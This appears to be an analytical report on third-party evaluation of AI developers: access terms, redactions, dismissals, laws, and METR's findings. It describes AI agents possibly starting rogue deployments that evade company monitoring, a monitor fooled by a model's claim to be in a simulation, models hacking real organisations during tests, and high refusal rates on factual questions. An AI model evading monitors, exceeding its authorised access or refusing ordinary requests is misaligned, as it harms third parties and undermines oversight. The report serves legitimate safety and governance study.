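In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticised the terms, saying that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches it, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

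A developer can have honest reasons for keeping its messages private, since messaging channels mix safety matters with personal information and business strategy. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* acknowledges that access to them is hard to limit. Without that access, an evaluator may learn how staff should respond when a monitor raises an alarm, but not what they said to one another when it happened. Thezvi objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They test models and safeguards and do not audit the company.

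Goodfire's work is more like a contractor's than an independent evaluator's, because OpenAI's researchers will use the results to improve their models. The work may well make the models safer. It will do less to help outsiders judge OpenAI, though Goodfire plans to publish some findings.

### Who controls publication

In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks that followed told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control. They said the companies feared that reports could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators could take information to rivals. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

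Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

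A week later, Anthropic described three tiers of access for evaluators, Reuters reported. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, with similar publication rights and the most access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest. Anthropic said that its other partnerships had more limited access and publication rights than METR's. That would make Accenture, which Anthropic pays, less free to publish than METR, which it does not pay.

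Published assessments show what developers have been able to remove in practice:

| Assessment | Developer's rights over the text | What readers could learn about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack (August) | OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the agreed account of scope and terms | How much the redactions mattered |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring system (October) | Only a broad summary was for publication, and OpenAI could redact it | Nothing, unless OpenAI agreed |
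| METR on the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report (October) | Anthropic could redact any part or veto the whole review | Anthropic made no redactions |
| METR on how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research (November) | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Whether it did so, and whether findings depended on what it removed |
| Apollo at OpenAI (began in November) | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions |

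The monitoring review had the least favorable terms for outside readers. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had patched the faults affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. The full report may still have made OpenAI's systems safer, because it went to the people who could repair the faults.

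A developer that has the right to block a report won't necessarily use it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed Anthropic's veto and said that they had changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text. This is only partly reassuring, because evaluators who know about a veto may leave a contentious finding out of the first draft. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes also relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and they expected better terms in future.

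Anthropic used its redaction right more heavily a few weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day under the same redaction right, likewise describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Readers know what METR concluded and that much of the supporting evidence is missing, but they can't check the reasoning, which matters less to those who already trust METR.

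Anthropic said that its redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. This explanation is plausible, and it shows why a narrow redaction right is hard to draft. Amodei had proposed limiting redactions to material that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged or confidential to third parties. But METR was assessing how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research, which is itself commercially sensitive. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* would forbid redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable. An evaluator could use such a rule to challenge an obvious abuse, but not the redaction of a paragraph that contains both a trade secret and a warning.

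Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against publishing gossip or a misunderstanding as fact. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it can't publish the information.

### Who hears unresolved concerns

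A finding that the public never sees can still reduce risk if it reaches someone with the power to act. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that evaluators report first to a senior employee responsible for safety. Serious or unresolved concerns would then go to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and in exceptional cases to a government agency. *Embedded Assessments* acknowledges that developers may be less willing to take part if evaluators can report them to the government.

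METR's public report on its first embedded assessment at Anthropic, in March 2026, describes no formal procedure that would have applied if Anthropic had refused to fix a fault. OpenAI lists oversight and dispute resolution among its protocols for the November assessments.

Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them where to look. In October, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private, according to Reuters. Days earlier, a dispute at OpenAI had raised the question of how freely staff could talk to outsiders.

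#### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He also wrote that "talking to METR was my job". The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing intellectual property, and AP's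 *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the researchers' open letter as saying he took care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". Wang said the dismissals would frighten other employees out of raising concerns or working closely with outsiders.

OpenAI rejected this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It also said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that it forgave good-faith mistakes and that it remained committed to outside assessors.

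OpenAI has not said publicly what the three did, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company is entitled to dismiss staff who leak secrets, and it may have good reasons for not discussing individual cases. But the dismissals could deter cooperation even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees who don't know what they are allowed to discuss have a reason to tell evaluators less. CNBC reported that Balesni said on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak, though his account is second-hand and he is a party to the dispute.

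Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to end or reduce its work with METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. According to thezvi, all three regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-like access. The list of approved contacts gives some support to their view.

### What laws and public commitments require

Developers' safety policies largely let the developers decide when to use outside evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind as providing for outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". Laws and public agreements go further, but few require a developer to accept an outside evaluator.

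| Measure | What it provides | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Qualified, independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations | Only those that sign it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers publish their approach to third-party assessment and hire a third party each year to audit their compliance | Yes |
| Two California laws of 2026 | A framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors | They set rules for verification; a duty to undergo it would be a separate step |
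| FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress | Independent verification organisations at the federal level | Not unless Congress passes it |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Companies work with an independent external auditor or evaluator | No |

President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Reuters reports that it is one page long and doesn't specify how the reviews should work. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced the November assessments. Thezvi finds it plausible that those assessments satisfy the accord but fall well short of Altman's pledge, which suggests that the accord requires little.

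California's laws could make it easier to tell a qualified auditor from an unqualified one. Anthropic and OpenAI supported them, and CNBC reports that OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement for technical assessments. A developer that already pays for evaluators may want its rivals to bear the same cost, so company support doesn't mean a law is weak. But developers have more to gain from a registry of auditors if they can choose whom to hire from it.

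Lawsuits can also bring internal information to light, which may make developers more cautious about sharing it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that incident reports and board minutes may become subject to compulsory disclosure once a developer has given them to an evaluator. California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A developer facing such a lawsuit has a legal reason to limit what it gives evaluators, even if it doesn't want to hide risks from them. Agreements with evaluators can provide for notice to the developer and confidential treatment in court, but they can't override a court order.

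Of the measures in the table, the Illinois law sets the clearest duty, since large developers must have an audit every year. Many plants in Gujarat ignored a similar duty, so much will depend on enforcement. Developers also hire their own auditors, as those plants did. The audit covers compliance with the law, including the duty to publish a safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework and poor tests might still pass.

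## What outside assessments of AI companies have found

A contract can limit what an evaluator sees and publishes, but even an evaluator with good terms may find nothing useful. Published assessments help show whether outsiders find things the developer missed or judged differently, and whether anyone acts on those findings. METR has written many of the most detailed assessments, so the evidence partly reflects one organisation's methods and working relationships.

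### Four developers in one assessment

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the AI agents they use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw reasoning the model writes before acting. The companies also shared non-public information about how they use and monitor AI. The study's timing didn't depend on any product launch. An internal model can do damage before any customer has access to it, so a test just before release could come too late.

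METR assessed whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected agents to become able to make rogue deployments substantially more robust over the following months.

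A developer could have reached a similar conclusion about its own agents, but it couldn't have examined those of its three competitors. An outsider that works with several companies can tell whether a problem is common across the industry or specific to one company. Readers of the public report get little of this benefit because METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, so a hospital choosing between two of the four as a supplier would learn almost nothing about which was safer.

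None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements. But each could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without any announcement until it approved its information for publication, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left.

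A company with embarrassing results has the most reason to withdraw, so undisclosed withdrawals would tend to make AI agents look safer in the report than they are. The report's warnings are therefore easier to trust than its reassurances. If a fifth company had withdrawn because its agents were especially dangerous, the warning about small rogue deployments would still hold, but the finding that agents couldn't make those deployments highly robust might not.

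METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected the work. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful evaluator would drop many such claims anyway, but outsiders can't know whether METR would have dropped the same ones if it hadn't needed the company's cooperation.

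### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes reports arguing that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without its redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. METR warned at the time that its practices wouldn't hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

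In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again from the unredacted text. It found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly. The review also summarized what Anthropic had redacted from the public version.

METR's review in May was much more critical. The section under review argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

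METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticizes a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model for having only 16 respondents, for the framing of its questions, and for its coarse choice of answers. METR's earlier research had also found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. The small sample matters because, if a sixth of the relevant staff would say yes to a question about some worrying ability, 16 people picked at random would all say no about one time in twenty.

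Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. This hardly changes the calculation, but the error got into the report and an outsider caught it.

Anthropic's argument had a larger gap. Anthropic had considered whether a model could fully automate research, but METR pointed out that a model might greatly speed up research well before then, which could also be dangerous. A better survey wouldn't have fixed this, because Anthropic needed to look at a different question.

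METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests, and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field, suggested that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. A pass-or-fail review would have hidden this reliance on other evidence. That matters for later models, because if Anthropic had kept the same method, it could have reached the same conclusion about a dangerous model.

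#### What Anthropic changed

METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote a second review that anticipated the changes. It published both reviews and recommended the first, which covers the report as METR originally received it. If METR had published only the second review, readers would have seen an improved report without learning how weak the first version was.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, did discuss partial speed-ups. Anthropic may have been responding to the criticism, or it may have planned this anyway. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that, in the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that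 the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader of the public report would probably have assumed a wider margin. Anthropic's staff already knew how narrow the margin was, so METR's contribution was to inform the public. Anthropic had the right to redact this comparison but let METR publish it.

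The difference mattered because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after the review appeared, writing that, on her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes her comment.

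### The pace of AI development at Anthropic

METR did that review as part of a larger study, for which it worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because dangerous capabilities could appear suddenly if AI systems made AI development much faster. METR received Anthropic's forecasts and data on training, computing power and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and it interviewed the staff responsible. It didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

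METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The estimate varies with the choice of data and method:

| Calculation | Speed of progress since October 2025, compared with before |
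|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's own earlier figure | 1.7 times |

A speed-up of 1.9 means Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's older models, in which case part of the speed-up isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

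Most of the METR staff who worked on the project accepted the estimate of roughly double, but substantial uncertainty and internal disagreement remained. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic would make about 16 months of progress in a year at 1.3, and three years of progress at 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up at the time of the study, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

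According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, because staff had given them little thought and one person's output doesn't determine the pace of a whole company. METR was as cautious about these polls, which suggested higher risk, as it had been in May, when it refused to accept a staff survey as proof of low risk.

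#### What the study told Anthropic and the public

Anthropic seems to have learned little from the study. METR's figure was higher than Anthropic's 1.7 because it included data from newer, unreleased models (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. People outside the company benefited most, because they had never had an independent estimate based on this much internal data.

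This result also threatened Anthropic less than most unfavourable findings would. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, and faster progress can attract investors even as it worries safety researchers. The result supported Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. The study is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a finding that could stop a profitable release.

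McCandlish promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where the company stood against its safety policy, and take new steps on safety and security. These were still plans when METR's report came out, and he didn't say how much METR's findings had influenced them.

#### How the redactions limit public checking

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish defended Anthropic's removal of most of the key evidence. He argued that the evidence was commercially sensitive and that publishing it could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work, but thought Anthropic had made the right decision.

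Both are reasons to keep the evidence from competitors, but a second evaluator or a government institute could still see it under the same confidentiality terms and check METR's reasoning without publishing the details.

A second opinion would be especially useful here because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR reported that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. Not seeing the evidence matters more to readers when the experts who have seen all of it disagree, because readers then have no way to judge which side has the better argument. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

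METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. According to thezvi, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks, so other researchers can't look for something METR missed.

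Even a careful researcher who relies on public data about released models could misjudge how fast AI is progressing. Thezvi notes that someone who looked only at those models could argue that progress hadn't sped up, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos. Results from unreleased models undermine that argument, but outsiders can't repeat the tests because they don't have access to those models.

Redactions did not have this effect in the earlier reviews. Anthropic removed material from its own report, and METR read the full version and could describe what was missing, so readers had the developer's argument and an outsider's opinion of the gaps in it. In the November study, Anthropic removed evidence from the outsider's report, and no other outsider had read the full version. METR's table of the redacted evidence helps, but readers have to rely on METR to describe the gaps in the evidence for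 its own conclusions.

### Short assessments inside the companies

Some assessments have been much shorter. In early 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic on a red-teaming exercise, trying to get past the company's safeguards. An Anthropic employee had proposed the collaboration, and some of its findings first appeared in the report on the four developers. Both this exercise and a six-day outside assessment at OpenAI found weaknesses.

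Testers can learn some things about safeguards from outside a company. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent attempted a second task alongside its assigned one, while another model monitored it for signs of the second task. The monitor's performance depended on how strong it was compared with the agent. An evaluator can run such an experiment on its own computers, but the results won't show how a particular developer has set up its monitoring or whether anyone responds to an alarm.

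If one person can find weaknesses in three weeks, a developer can benefit from even a small outside assessment. The results don't show how the two companies compare on safety, because the assessors had different amounts of time, and a longer search of a safer system can find more weaknesses than a shorter search of a less safe one. The results also don't show how many weaknesses remain.

The October review gave readers independent evidence of faults in OpenAI's monitoring system, but without a retest, they have only the company's word that its patches fixed them. A day or two of retesting might have shown whether the patches worked.

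There is good reason to withhold the details of such weaknesses, since an attacker could use them. A public report could still state how many serious faults the evaluators found, how many of those the developer already knew about, and how many repairs the evaluators tested. Readers could judge from those numbers alone whether the evaluators had added anything.

METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, published on 26 August, was a different kind of assessment because it came after the failure. The investigators studied how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Such an investigation can correct or add to a company's own account, and its lessons may prevent a repeat. It can't show that an outside evaluator would have noticed the danger beforehand, because Hugging Face and OpenAI already knew about the attack when the investigators began.

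### Tests by a rival

A competing developer can also act as evaluator. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from tests each had run on the other's models. Both companies relaxed some of their outer safeguards so that the tests would measure the behavior of the models themselves.

When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, whereas its own reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes. Which behaviour is better depends on the use. A doctor might prefer a refusal to a possible error, while someone looking for ideas might not.

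A rival that assesses another company's models has skilled staff, plenty of computing power and no need for that company's fees, so it avoids several weaknesses of a small paid contractor. But it gains customers if the other company looks unsafe, which gives it a reason to be harsh. In an exchange, each side also knows that the other is about to publish results on its own models, which could lead both to soften their criticism. Nobody can tell from the published results which incentive was stronger.

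Each company also used tests it had developed while working on its own models. It may already have fixed the faults those tests detect, so its own models would tend to do well on them. Swapping tests as well as models would have helped reveal this advantage.

The models were already on sale, so the exchange couldn't have prevented their release. It is still evidence that two competitors can test each other and publish unflattering results. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the results are of little use for judging the models that either company sells in late 2026.

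### Missing comparisons and unpublished costs

Developers agreed to take part in all of these assessments. Anthropic appears in most of them, so it has received much of the published criticism. Counting criticisms would make it look worse than a company that allowed no outsiders in, even if that company had more faults. Estimates of how common faults are across the industry have the same problem, because companies that refuse scrutiny contribute no findings.

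None of the assessments compared an outside team's results with those of an in-house team that had examined the same system with equal time and access, so it is difficult to say what separation added. A company could make the comparison by having both teams search independently. If, for example, the insiders found 20 faults and the outsiders found 10, with 5 appearing on both lists, the outsiders would have added 5 faults to the insiders' 20.

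The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total number of faults. The insiders found half of the faults that the outsiders found. If the insiders also found half of the remaining faults, their 20 are about half of the total, so there would be around 40 faults, about 15 of which neither team found. If the teams tend to notice the same obvious faults, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Even so, this estimate would be more informative than a list of faults from one team.

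Anthropic already has some of the material needed to compare internal and outside reviews. The documents it gave METR for the May review included a draft of an internal review of the same risk report. Publishing the main criticisms from both reviews would show whether Anthropic's own reviewers had noticed the weak survey and the missing argument about partial speed-ups.

Information about cost is also scarce. For some assessments the available figures give a rough idea of the work involved:

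| Assessment | Known effort |
|---|---|
| Pace of development at Anthropic | About two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks; about 15 interviews |
| Red-teaming exercise at Anthropic | One person for three weeks |
| On-site assessment at OpenAI | Six days |
| Hugging Face investigation | Two employees and a contractor |
| Review of Anthropic's automated-research section | Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions |

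The study of Anthropic's pace took about 27 person-weeks of work, nine times as much as the red-teaming exercise. At 40 hours a week, that is about 1,100 hours. At a hypothetical $150 an hour, the evaluators' time would cost $165,000, a tiny sum for a company of Anthropic's size.

That figure leaves out much of the oversight cost. Anthropic's staff had to prepare data, give interviews and decide what to redact, and its lawyers and security staff were probably involved too. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also supplied free tokens. OpenAI and xAI have given METR access and tokens for its evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research*, so METR's spending understates the cost of its work. A delayed release could cost a company more than any other part of an assessment, but none of these assessors had the power to impose one.

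## What incident reports show about testing by outside contractors

Tests by outside contractors can themselves cause harm. In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations during tests by Irregular, a cybersecurity company that developers use to find out how good a model is at hacking before they release it. Anthropic and OpenAI supplied models without their usual safeguards against hacking, because the safeguards would have hidden what the models could do.

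The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The network was not supposed to be connected to the internet, but it was, and some models looked for their target among real companies.

### Four developers and one contractor

Anthropic published the first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July. OpenAI (2026) followed five days later. Meta and Google confirmed their cases only after news outlets reported them.

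| Developer | Date of test | Date found | Date disclosed | Organisations affected | Stated cause | Who found or reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January (one incident); April or later (three) | August (the January incident); 24 July (the others) | 9 September; 30 July | Three in the July report; more in the January incident | A misunderstanding with Irregular and a misconfigured test environment | Anthropic |
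| OpenAI | Not given | By 29 July | 4 August | One website | A misconfigured test environment and a fictional name that matched a real one | Irregular |
| Meta | Not given | By late July, on Irregular's account | 5 August | One | A misconfiguration by Irregular | Irregular told the affected developers |
| Google | May | By late July, on Irregular's account | 18 September | Three | Unintended internet access; in one case, a matching name | Irregular told the affected developers |

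Adding up the organisations attacked in each report would probably count one of them several times. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers made up a company name for one exercise and didn't notice that a little-known website had the same name. Models from several customers then attacked that site. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe a clash of names, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports one in Google's case.

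The most serious incident in Anthropic's July report involved Claude Opus 4.7, which obtained login details and several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, harmful software published by Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Google said that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases once it recognised that the companies were real, and that it did no harm, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*

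Irregular and Anthropic describe the extent of the error differently. Irregular traces it to a single test scenario and says that the later disclosures all concern the problem Anthropic made public on 30 July. Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. The two companies may be counting different things, because the matching name belonged to one scenario while an open connection could affect many. Withdrawing that one scenario would protect the company whose name matched, but it wouldn't close the connection in the others. Irregular says that it has dealt with both problems.

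### What each side knew about the connection

Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in its statement to CNN, which Gold reported. Anthropic also mentions a misconfiguration, but puts it down to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. From the two companies' accounts, the position before July looks roughly like this:

| | Anthropic | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Knew | That its prompt told the model it had no internet access, and that the model lacked its usual safeguards | How it had built the simulated network, and that realistic tests sometimes need a controlled internet connection |
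| Assumed | That the prompt was true | That the fictional company had no real namesake, and apparently that models would keep to the internal addresses in their instructions |
| Could have checked | The connection before the runs, and the transcripts during or after them | The connection and the company name before each run, and the network logs afterwards |

Neither company has explained exactly what the misunderstanding was. Irregular may have set up the network for tests that needed a connection while Anthropic wrote its prompt for tests that didn't. A single team would have had a better chance of avoiding that failure of communication. Or both companies may have wanted a closed network and someone at Irregular set it up wrongly, a mistake an in-house engineer could make just as easily. Anthropic's statement that neither side knew of the open connection until late July fits the second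 explanation better, but Irregular's promise of a clearer process for agreeing on each test's "setup, assumptions, and parameters" fits the first.

Either way, the false statement in the prompt made the error more dangerous, because a model told it had no internet access could treat any real company it came across as part of the exercise. Anthropic accepts that its models might have behaved differently if the prompt had told them about the internet connection.

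The earliest known incident was in January, and Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, so the error went unnoticed for about six months. The connection may not have been open in every test during that time. Short deadlines probably made the error harder to catch. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a release, and single runs in Anthropic's incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. A 34-hour run uses about 70% of a 48-hour window, which leaves little time for anyone to read what the model did.

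### The cost of checking afterwards

Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found the three incidents, which involved six runs. Anthropic used AI agents for the search because reading every run at ten minutes each would have taken one person about 12 years of full-time work. A run that lasted all day would take much longer than ten minutes to read.

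The search missed a set of transcripts that contained the January incident. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to investigate. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. If Claude's review cost ten cents a transcript, an invented figure, it alone would have cost $920,000. The oversight also took staff time, and Anthropic suspended outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for weeks.

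Checking the connection before the first run would have taken far less work than the review, and it would have protected the companies that the models attacked. After the review, those companies could only be told about the attacks. Anthropic lists such a check, along with live monitoring of the tests, among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called this a matter of "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

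Reviews after the fact can also miss incidents. Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation and the monitor also treated the run as one. Irregular says ordinary security tools are of limited use in a hacking test because they flag attacks the model is supposed to make. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

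### One specialist for several developers

By using Irregular, each developer gained access to skills it would have struggled to build alone. Anthropic says that outside partners offer a wider range of test environments than it could create itself. But a mistake by a shared tester can affect every developer that uses it. The economic argument for sharing a test suite included a similar warning about gaps in the suite, and in this case the mistake also harmed people outside the test.

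Suppose that four developers each use a different contractor, and each contractor has a 5% chance of leaving a connection open. The chance that at least one developer is affected is then about 19%, and the chance that all four are is one in 160,000. If they all use the same contractor, both chances are 5%. The average number of developers affected is the same, but failures are rarer and larger with a shared contractor. A shared contractor may also make fewer mistakes because it gets more practice, so sharing could still be safer.

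A shared contractor can also spread a warning quickly. Anthropic identified its incidents on Friday 24 July and told Irregular the following Monday. By Wednesday, Irregular had told OpenAI about a similar incident with OpenAI's models. If OpenAI had used a different contractor with the same fault, it might have continued testing for months. But a shared contractor can only pass on a warning if somebody notices the first failure. Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, and a warning then could have prevented any later incidents at the other developers.

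Irregular told all the affected developers in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), but Google's case became public only about seven weeks later. Google said it had no need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended. It had made sure that the three companies knew. Irregular knew about all the cases but timed its own report to follow its customers' statements. Anyone judging the contractor from public information in August would therefore not have known about one of its four affected customers.

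When something goes wrong at a shared contractor, its customers lose their tester at the same time. Irregular paused the affected evaluations, and Semafor reports that the company cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it had a new way to contain them. Developers with few other specialists to turn to must then delay a release, test in-house or go ahead with less evidence.

### Two tests without an outside contractor

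Two other failures that summer help show how much the division of work contributed. In one, OpenAI was testing its own models in its own environment. In the other, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing several developers' models in an environment it had built and ran itself. The institute is independent of the developers, but it didn't need to ask a contractor whether the connection was open.

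#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

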